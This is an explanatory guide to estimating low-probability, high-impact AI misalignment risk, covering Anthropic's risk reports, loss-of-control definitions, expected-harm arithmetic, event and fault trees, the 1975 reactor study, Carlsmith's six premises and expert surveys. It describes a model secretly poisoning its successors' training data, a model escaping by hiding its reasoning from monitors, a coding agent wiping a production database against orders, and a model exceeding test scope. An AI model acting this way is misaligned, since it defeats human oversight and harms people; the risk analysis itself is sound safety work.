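# How to estimate and plan around low-probability, high-impact AI misalignment risks

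## What a misalignment risk estimate refers to

Misalignment risk is the risk that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm by acting on aims or reasoning that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Researchers and governments worry most about catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, or the destabilisation of global systems. No AI system has caused such a catastrophe, so estimates of its probability have to rely on indirect evidence, such as test results, smaller incidents and expert judgement.

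Since 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, has published risk reports in which it argues for a rating, such as "very low" or "low", of the catastrophic risk its models pose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Even a small chance of immense harm can justify expensive precautions, so a low rating is not enough to rule them out. Many AI researchers think the overall risk from AI is far higher than a developer's rating of its current models would suggest, partly because people are estimating different things.

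### How misaligned behaviour could lead to catastrophe

Anthropic's report of August 2026, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), defines misalignment in terms of single computations inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it influences or could influence the output, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Honest mistakes do not count. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, likewise separate misalignment from "pure malfunctions", and argue that either could make people lose control of an AI system. An estimate of misalignment risk therefore leaves out some of the ways AI systems can go badly wrong.

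A model's misalignment can lead to catastrophe without the model attacking anyone. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight pathways, and in one of them a model corrupts the training data of future models. At the time, Anthropic's staff heavily used Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model, for coding and generating data. Suppose a model in this position aims to make its successors hard for people to correct. It adds examples that teach this trait to the data it generates, and reviewers miss them. The next model learns the trait, passes its safety tests and gets wider access than its predecessor, perhaps inside other companies and governments. By the time its operators notice that it resists correction, the original model may be out of service. The new model runs systems the operators cannot do without, and they have no practical way to shut it down.

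### Degrees of loss of control

"Loss of control" can refer to outcomes of very different sizes. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 had enough detail for a rough estimate of economic damage. They ranked those 12 by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and from the result they distinguished three degrees:

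- Deviation: events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: events that cause great damage or suffering, and that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: events of the greatest severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. This is the $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation, that a 2011 US government risk assessment used to class a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The top of their scale, where the extinction scenarios lie, is $550 trillion, almost 400,000 times higher. An estimate of the chance of "loss of control" could refer to anything in that range unless it specifies the degree.

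The taxonomy is presented as rough. It uses one damage figure for both severity and persistence, so its graph cannot distinguish a huge but brief disaster from a smaller one that nobody can stop. It also leaves out gradual human disempowerment because that is so uncertain.

Official definitions of loss of control also differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers that case, which would mean that loss of control has already happened. The report's definition does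 not cover it, and loss of control in that sense may never happen. Two careful forecasters could therefore agree on the facts and still give opposite answers about whether loss of control will occur.

### Frequency and degree of belief

A probability can be a frequency, the share of trials in which something happens. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%) the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, though it describes nothing close to a catastrophe.

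That 21% is also a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. The figure is the rate of unsanctioned action under those conditions and is weak evidence about ordinary use. The chance that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If a model had a 10% chance of running under such conditions and a 21% chance of taking unsanctioned action when it did, the chance of both would be 2.1%.

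There are no trials to count for extinction, so a probability here is a degree of belief, which is a person's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, given the available evidence. Two people can hold different degrees of belief on the same evidence without either having miscounted. Frequencies still bear on these beliefs. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Those incidents were evidence about how the models behave when they have the chance to do damage, though they were not catastrophes.

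### Expected harm

Expected harm combines probability with size. For each possible outcome one multiplies its probability by its harm, and then adds up the results:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 0.001 × 8,000,000,000, or 8 million expected deaths. The most likely result is still that nobody dies, but if the same gamble were taken a great many times, the average toll would be 8 million each time. If there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, that disaster is ten times as likely but adds only 10,000 expected deaths, about 0.12% of the total. The worst outcome can therefore dominate an assessment even when it is the least likely.

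The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio concludes from the same asymmetry that even a 1% chance of an event like extinction is unacceptable, as Fortune reported. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether expected harm is a good guide when probabilities become tiny.

Anthropic's August report defines risk as "the expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm induced by misaligned computations" from the models covered, as quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong. Under this definition, a risk can be low because misaligned behaviour is rare, because it would do little damage, or because safeguards would probably stop it, so a reader who takes "low" to mean "improbable" may misread the rating. Mowshowitz accepts the definition as accounting but does not see how anyone could calculate the total.

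### What an estimate has to specify

A usable estimate specifies the event, the level of harm that counts, the AI systems covered and the time period. It also states whether the AI system must cause the catastrophe or only make it more likely. Published ratings differ on most of these points.

Causation is the easiest to overlook. The model does not have to bring about the final disaster itself under any of the following wordings. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* assessed misaligned actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". By February 2026, Anthropic was assessing sabotage that "raises the risk of future catastrophic outcomes". METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, wrote of catastrophes "substantially enabled by" the model's misaligned actions.

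Anthropic's example of the scale it had in mind was a model that increases the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that later AI systems have a 10% chance of causing human extinction, that sabotage by a current model would raise this to 15%, and that the chance of such sabotage is 1%. The current model then adds 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05 percentage points, to the chance of extinction, which comes to 4 million expected deaths. Later systems would cause all of these deaths, so an estimate restricted to harm that the current model does directly would be zero.

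The level of harm and the range of behaviour also changed between reports. The August report refers to "significantly harmful outcomes" instead of February's "catastrophic outcomes", which on its face lowers the bar and so widens the event. It also narrows the event by excluding honest mistakes, whereas the February report included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The two ratings therefore do not measure quite the same thing, although Anthropic attributed the higher rating to the incidents, not to the wording.

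Ratings also go out of date. The August report covers the situation up to 15 July 2026 and concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses a different section of that report and came out in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks "from July 15th models were low", but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Its judgment of low risk is limited to the July models, and Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5, by the time the review came out.

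Finally, an estimate should state whose risk it measures. Absolute risk is the whole risk that a practice creates, and marginal risk is what one developer adds to the risk others already create. Anthropic assesses both, and defines absolute risk as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. Suppose other developers' systems create a 5% chance of catastrophe and one more company brings the total to 5.2%. That company's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. Its absolute risk, in Anthropic's sense, is the total if the whole industry copied it, which might be 1% or 10% depending on how careful the company is compared with its rivals.

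A developer's marginal risk can fall when its competitors become more reckless, even if its own systems are no safer. For example, if a company's systems have a 1% chance of causing extinction and nobody else's systems pose any danger, the company adds one percentage point to the total risk. If other systems already create a 50% chance of extinction, and the two dangers are independent, the same company adds only half a point, because half the time extinction would have happened anyway.

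### How the period changes the number

A probability per month and a probability per decade can describe the same danger and look nothing alike. Take a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each assessment period. The chance of getting through one period safely is 0.999, and the chance of getting through 60 of them is 0.999 multiplied by itself 60 times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

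1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.058, or about 5.8%.

Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so 60 reporting periods would take 15 to 30 years. The 0.1% figure is only an example, since the company's verbal ratings have no agreed numerical meaning.

This calculation assumes that the periods are independent and that the risk stays the same. Neither assumption is safe for AI. Suppose the whole 0.1% is the chance that a developer's models share one hidden flaw that would certainly cause a disaster in the first period. If that period passes safely, the flaw is ruled out, and the total over any number of periods remains 0.1%. New and more capable models, however, push the risk up. With six-month periods, a constant and independent 0.1% comes to about 2% over ten years. If the risk instead starts at 0.1% and grows by a quarter every six months, the ten-year total is about 30%. A reader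 can't tell from a rating for one period which of these cases applies.

### Two estimates from 2026

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This seemed to contradict Anthropic, which less than a month earlier had rated the misalignment risk from its models "low". Hubinger also publicly backed Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control.

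| Who and when | Event | AI systems covered | Period | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Sabotage that raises the risk of later catastrophe | All its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6 | Present models | Very low but not negligible |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Misaligned actions that raise the risk of significantly harmful outcomes | Chiefly Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Situation up to 15 July 2026 | Low |
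| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Any, including future superintelligence | Next ten years | More than 10% |

Most of the conflict disappears once it is clear which systems each estimate covers. In the same statement, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'*, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and said the danger lay in future systems that might improve themselves and escape human control. Hubinger took the same position in an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, writing that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that aligning much more capable ones remains an open problem. Anthropic's rating covers only present models, though it includes harm that those models might pass on to later ones.

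The events also differ. Hubinger's event includes only extinction, but it may include more causes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two routes to an AI catastrophe that experts generally fear: people turn powerful AI into a weapon, or they lose control of it. "AI kills all humans" could cover both, while a misalignment rating covers only harm from the system's own misaligned behaviour.

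The difference in time period alone would explain much of the gap between a low rating for current models and a high estimate for the decade. A constant risk that adds up to 10% over ten years is about 0.5% every six months, or 0.26% every three, which some assessors might call low. But Hubinger worries about a danger that grows with capability, so a constant risk is a poor model of it. A better model splits the estimate by whether superintelligence arrives. If the chance of its arrival within ten years were 50%, and the chance of extinction given its arrival were 20%, the risk over the decade would be 10% even if today's models posed none. These figures are illustrative, but they show how the low rating and the high estimate can both be right.

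The two estimates are still connected. Some of Anthropic's pathways work by making future models more dangerous, so the harm they do depends on how dangerous those models would otherwise have been. In the sabotage example above, the increase in risk added 4 million expected deaths to a 10% baseline, but the same proportional increase would add only 400,000 to a 1% baseline. Someone who shares Hubinger's view of the coming decade therefore has to be more confident that present models will not commit sabotage before calling their expected harm low. Readers cannot check whether Anthropic's rating meets that standard, because "low" has no number attached.

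People who work on AI risk often give estimates in the tens of percent when surveyed, so Hubinger's is not unusual among them. Axios noted that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and other prominent researchers have voiced similar fears for years. Others think such figures are far too high. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the real harms on reckless experiments by companies chasing superintelligence. In Newport's view, the chance that superintelligence arrives is close to zero, and the 20% in the example above would hardly matter.

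## Breaking a catastrophe into steps

An AI catastrophe would be the last in a series of events, and some of the earlier events are easier to judge than the catastrophe itself. Analysts therefore often split it into steps, estimate each step and multiply. The rule for two events extends to longer chains. For three steps A, B and C, it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

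The rule is exact, but its inputs are hard to estimate because each probability after the first has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors and spacecraft call this kind of analysis probabilistic risk assessment, and they usually lay out the steps in event trees and fault trees.

### Event trees: forward from a cause

An event tree starts with an initiating event. The analyst lists the safeguards that could stop it, in the order they act, and splits the tree at each one into success and failure. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome, and the probability of that outcome is the product of the probabilities along the path.

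Take the pathway in which a model corrupts the training data of its successor. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a current model tries this. Data reviewers would catch 80% of such attempts. Safety tests would catch 70% of the flawed successors that result from the rest. Operators would manage to shut down 90% of the successors that pass the tests before they do lasting harm. All these numbers are invented, and they give four outcomes:

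| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch the corrupted data | 0.02 × 0.8 | 1.6% |
| Safety tests catch the successor | 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.28% |
| Operators shut the successor down in time | 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.108% |
| Nobody stops it | 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.012% |

The probabilities add up to the 2% at the start, and the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 8,300. The tree also predicts near misses, with about nine late shutdowns and more than 130 catches by reviewers for every catastrophe. If developers kept finding flawed models already in use while reviewers caught almost nothing, they would know the estimate was wrong before a catastrophe happened.

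### Fault trees: back from the harm

A fault tree works backward from the harm. The analyst puts the harm at the top, asks what would be enough to produce it, and repeats the question for each cause until someone can estimate the probability of every remaining event. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, while an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. If the causes are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and the probability at an OR gate is 1 minus the probability that none of them occurs.

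Suppose the harm is that a misaligned model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. This requires that the model tries to escape (1%) AND that the developer fails to stop it. The developer fails if nobody notices in time OR if the shutdown system does not work (3%). Nobody notices only if an automated monitor misses the attempt (10%) AND a human reviewer misses it too (20%). Working up from the bottom:

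- Nobody notices: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- The developer fails to stop the attempt: 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) ≈ 0.049
- The model escapes: 0.01 × 0.049 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fault tree is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it identifies the smallest combinations of failures that would produce the harm. Engineers call these minimal cut sets. The two in this example are an attempt with a broken shutdown system and an attempt that both the monitor and the reviewer miss. With the numbers added, the shutdown system is the bigger weakness, so a developer with money for one improvement should probably spend it there rather than on a second reviewer.

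That advice depends on the monitor and the reviewer failing independently. When a single cause makes both fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of two pumps that both fail because of the same incorrect maintenance. For AI, the monitor and the reviewer might both rely on the model's written reasoning, and a model that leaves its plans out of that reasoning would then get past both. If the reviewer misses 90% of the attempts that the monitor misses, the chance that nobody notices rises from 2% to 9%. Missed warnings then become the bigger weakness, and the chance of escape more than doubles, to about 0.12%.

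### The reactor study of 1975

The method owes much of its reputation to WASH-1400, a study of accidents at American nuclear power plants. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had wanted accident probabilities for years. A 1957 government study estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people, but its only source for the probability was a poll of experts. According to Bartel, some refused to give a number because they thought it would lend credence to the idea that such a number existed.

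Later attempts did no better. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two estimates that the AEC obtained in the mid-1960s. One relied on very limited operating data and could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The other put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year, and the regulatory staff considered it useless.

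In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again with a team that grew to nearly 60 experts. The team used fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed a decade earlier for the US missile programme, to estimate the chance that each safety system would fail. It used event trees to show how those failures could combine to cause accidents.

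Regulators had long assumed that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, and Rasmussen gave them a similar rough estimate in 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work. The draft study of August 1974 put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times higher. According to Wellock, the causes were as surprising as the total. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the huge ruptures that regulators had designed plants to withstand.

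The final report of 1975 nevertheless opened with a summary that presented reactors as less risky than plane crashes and other familiar dangers. Critics objected that the accident rates for reactors were highly uncertain, while those for aircraft came from long experience. After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, appointed a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

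In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged WASH-1400's method sound but poorly executed. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. WASH-1400 claimed to be accurate to within a factor of 5, but its data were thin, it handled common-cause failures badly, and it extended results from detailed studies of two reactors to 98 others. Some of its errors overstated the risk, such as giving operators no credit for their ability to improvise during an accident.

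The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Staff could use the study's figures to compare designs or rank possible accidents if they took account of the criticisms, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

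Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and coolant drained away. The operators, whose controls indicated that the valve had closed, made matters worse. This was a small leak compounded by human error, the kind of accident that WASH-1400 had identified as important. It strongly supported the study's ranking of causes, though one accident could not confirm the one-in-17,000 figure. Regulators gradually returned to the method. According to Bartel, Robert Budnitz, who had sat on the Lewis panel, said some 40 years after the study that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

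The ranking was useful even while the NRC could not rely on the total, and a ranking may be useful for AI in the same way. But Rasmussen's team had failure records for many pumps, valves and pipes, at least from other industries, while no such records exist for most steps in a misalignment pathway.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to misalignment is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that seek power over people in ways nobody intended, because power would help them achieve almost any objective. He estimates the probability that this leads to an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, whether or not it kills everyone.

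Carlsmith splits the event into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| By 2070… | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
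| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
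| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the product most. On the third, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. Ordinary testing should also expose many problems, unless the system successfully hides them. On the fifth, $1 trillion in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. That is far short of humans losing control, and damage on that scale might finally make governments act.

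The fourth premise, that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, shows why the probabilities have to be conditional. It may sound unlikely on its own, but Carlsmith gives it 65% because the earlier premises already assume that dangerous systems are tempting to deploy and that safe ones are much harder to build. In that situation, the least careful companies would probably deploy dangerous systems, and others would feel pressure to follow.

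In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The table shows how a change of that size could arise. A reader in 2026 might regard the first premise as practically certain, which alone would raise the product to 7.9%. But the other premises should probably change too, which is easy to overlook with a table like this. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise partly reflected the fact that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems arrive decades early, researchers have less time, and raising that premise to 55% brings the total to about 11%.

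### How the product can go wrong

An estimate that leaves out some routes to a catastrophe is too low, other things being equal. Carlsmith accepts that the six-premise figure is a lower bound for this reason. The premises don't cover, for example, a developer who might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

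No tree can include every possible accident, so the Lewis panel held that the analyst has to show with reasonable assurance that the missing ones contribute little to the overall risk. The panel counted an omission as significant if adding it would at least double that risk. It knew of no new accident sequence that had done so since 1975, though some members had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

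Reactor analysts could at least check their list against several hundred reactor-years of experience. Unlike a reactor, an AI system can also discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody had identified, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out. Any list of pathways has this problem, including Anthropic's list of eight. A partial remedy is to add a branch for "everything else" and give it an explicit probability, even though the number will be a guess, because leaving the branch out amounts to assuming that its probability is zero.

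Long chains can also make an estimate too low. People hesitate to call anything 99% likely, so they may give 90% to a step that is almost certain. Ten steps at 99% each multiply to about 90%, while ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%. An analyst could therefore make a catastrophe look less likely by splitting it into more steps. Carlsmith discusses this problem, along with omitted routes to catastrophe and the difficulty of imagining that the earlier premises have come true. Critics of multi-step arguments, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, call this kind of underestimate the "multiple stage fallacy".

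Failing to imagine that the earlier steps have happened can do even more damage to an estimate, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In a dangerous world, where alignment is hard and companies are careless, each step is 90% likely. In a safe world each step is 10% likely. The true probability is the average of the results for the two worlds:

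0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295, or about 30%

Now suppose an analyst considers each step separately. Averaged over the two worlds, each step is 50% likely, and multiplying the averages gives

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031, or about 3%

The answer is almost ten times too low, even though every average is correct. The analyst has overlooked what each step reveals about the others. The first step is indeed 50% likely. But if it happens, the world is probably the dangerous one, and the second step becomes 82% likely. After two steps the third is 89% likely, and the last two are each about 90% likely. Multiplying these figures gives the right answer:

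0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.30

To estimate the probability of each step correctly, the analyst has to assume that every earlier step has already gone wrong, consider what the world would probably be like in that case, and judge how likely the next step would be then. People may find this hard to do for events they do not expect to happen.

Ignoring dependence between steps can also lead an analyst to overestimate the risk. An early accident might frighten governments into imposing strict controls, which would make the later steps less likely. Carlsmith allows for this by expecting smaller failures to serve as warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster. It is still unclear which effect is stronger for AI. The answer depends on whether early failures are visible, and a model that secretly corrupted its successor's training data would give no warning.

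### Why split the event at all

Despite these problems with using steps, Carlsmith argues that estimating the catastrophe directly can hide how many separate things have to happen. If a catastrophe requires six conditions, anyone who estimates it directly still has to account for all six, but without writing them down. Bias in the step-by-step method is also not evidence that direct estimates are better.

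Writing out the steps lets people see where they disagree. Someone who raises Carlsmith's third figure from 40% to 80% and accepts the rest gets a total of 10.3% instead of 5.1%. That person and Carlsmith disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems, which researchers can investigate. They couldn't have learned this by comparing only their totals.

This works only if both accept the same tree. Experts who agree about every step may still disagree about the total, because some are thinking of routes or connections that the tree leaves out. Multiplying the agreed figures would then produce a number that many of them reject. Asking them to estimate the total directly as well is therefore worthwhile, as is looking for the reason if the two figures don't match.

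Rewording the argument is another check. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates it with fewer premises, and also in a form that asks how likely things are to go well. He makes the probabilities agree across the versions, but doubts that this removes much bias, because he was already used to thinking in six premises. The check would probably work better with people who had not seen the original version.

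### Recent attempts to adapt the method to AI

Researchers have begun to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI, but most of their estimates so far are for misuse, in which people use AI to do harm.

Wisakanto and colleagues explained in April 2025 why the engineering version does not transfer directly. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts this way, and its behaviour may change with further training. They compare the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

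Their framework has assessors trace harm forward from a system's capabilities and back from its possible effects on society, much as event trees and fault trees do. Assessors choose a probability band rather than an exact figure. A band may span an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The framework provides a procedure and a workbook for making estimates, but doesn't give an overall probability of misalignment.

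*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, goes further in quantifying risk. For cyberattacks, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every stage, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is then $10 million a year.

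They first estimate these factors for attackers without AI. Then they ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on a test of hacking ability. The experts give ranges, and a computer repeatedly draws values from them to produce a spread of possible totals. A developer could use the result, for instance, to estimate the chance that a model with a certain test score would add more than $1 billion to annual damage.

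Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control too, but they apply it quantitatively only to cyberattacks. This may be because criminals attacked computers long before they had AI, so analysts have a record to start from and need to estimate only what AI changes. Misaligned AI behaviour has no counterpart in a world without AI, so an analyst would have to estimate the whole risk, including how often a model would "attempt" anything.

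The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. The paper concentrates on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, and does not offer a complete quantitative model for either.

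They do discuss a tool that could help with dependence, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows run from each factor to the factors it influences, with a table of conditional probabilities for each factor. In the example of the two worlds, the network would have one factor for the kind of world, with an arrow to each of the five steps, and it would give the correct 30%. But somebody has to fill in the tables. A step that depends on three earlier yes-or-no factors needs eight probabilities instead of one, and Jackson and colleagues warn that well-calibrated figures are hard to get from experts.

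Of these works, only Carlsmith's estimates the probability of catastrophe from misalignment, and its inputs are one person's judgements. Carlsmith calls them unstable, and the overall probability ranges from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high ones. Carlsmith also warns that discussing the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about it may have affected the figures in ways that are hard to correct.

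## Asking experts and forecasters

Carlsmith's estimate depended on one person's judgement. When many people answer the same question, their individual mistakes partly cancel out, so the combined answer is usually more accurate than a typical single one. Adding more people does not remove mistakes that everyone shares.

### How to run an elicitation

Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements from people. Suppose a government wants to know how likely it is that misaligned AI will kill more than a million people within five years. A careful organiser would take six steps:

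1. Fix the question. The wording states the event, the level of harm, the deadline and what counts as AI causing it, so that everyone estimates the same thing.
2. Give all participants the same evidence, such as test results and incident records, including whatever goes against the organiser's own view.
3. Take private estimates. Each person gives a best guess and a range. Privacy keeps a famous colleague's number from influencing the rest.
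4. Exchange reasons. Participants read each other's estimates and arguments without names attached. Some will find that they misread the question, or that others know of evidence they had missed.
5. Ask for new private estimates, with no pressure to agree.
6. Combine the answers by a rule chosen in advance, and publish the spread along with the result.

This is roughly the Delphi method, which researchers have used since the 1960s for questions with little data. The repeated rounds remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding. Estimates may converge because people found the better argument or because they prefer not to stand out, so convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

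### Three large studies

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers on this subject, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They sent a questionnaire to people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The survey did not include a discussion among respondents.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was much more intensive. For about four months, 169 people made forecasts alone and in teams and wrote out their reasons. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, later published the results on AI.

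The most recent of the three is a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated only the kinds they said they knew about.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
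| 661 AI researchers | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | None | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| 88 superforecasters | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | The same as for the superforecasters | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Delphi panel (125 claimed expertise on this risk) | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals or values causes catastrophic harm, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Mean about 17%, or 9% with mitigations |

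Only the Delphi question and the question about inability to control AI are about misalignment, the latter only approximately. The others cover any AI catastrophe, including one in which people use AI as a weapon.

Extinction caused by an inability to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave the higher median, as also happened in the 2022 edition of the survey. Nobody contradicted themselves, because Grace and colleagues showed each person only one version. But the result means that wording alone can change the answer by a factor of two, perhaps because a specific danger is easier to imagine than "future AI advances".

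### Why superforecasters and experts disagreed

In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The organisers gave prizes for good arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

Part of the disagreement was about whether very advanced AI would arrive soon enough to cause extinction by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated that risk again, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so most of the gap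 must have come from something else.

In the teams' written explanations, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI system might use engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, might improve itself until it found a method, and would need to succeed only once.

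The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other participants would say, and earned more the closer they came. The superforecasters who did best at this gave an even lower median for extinction by 2100, 0.088%. Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community that often discusses forecasts together. They were no better at predicting the experts, so the lower median may not mean that more skilled forecasters are less worried.

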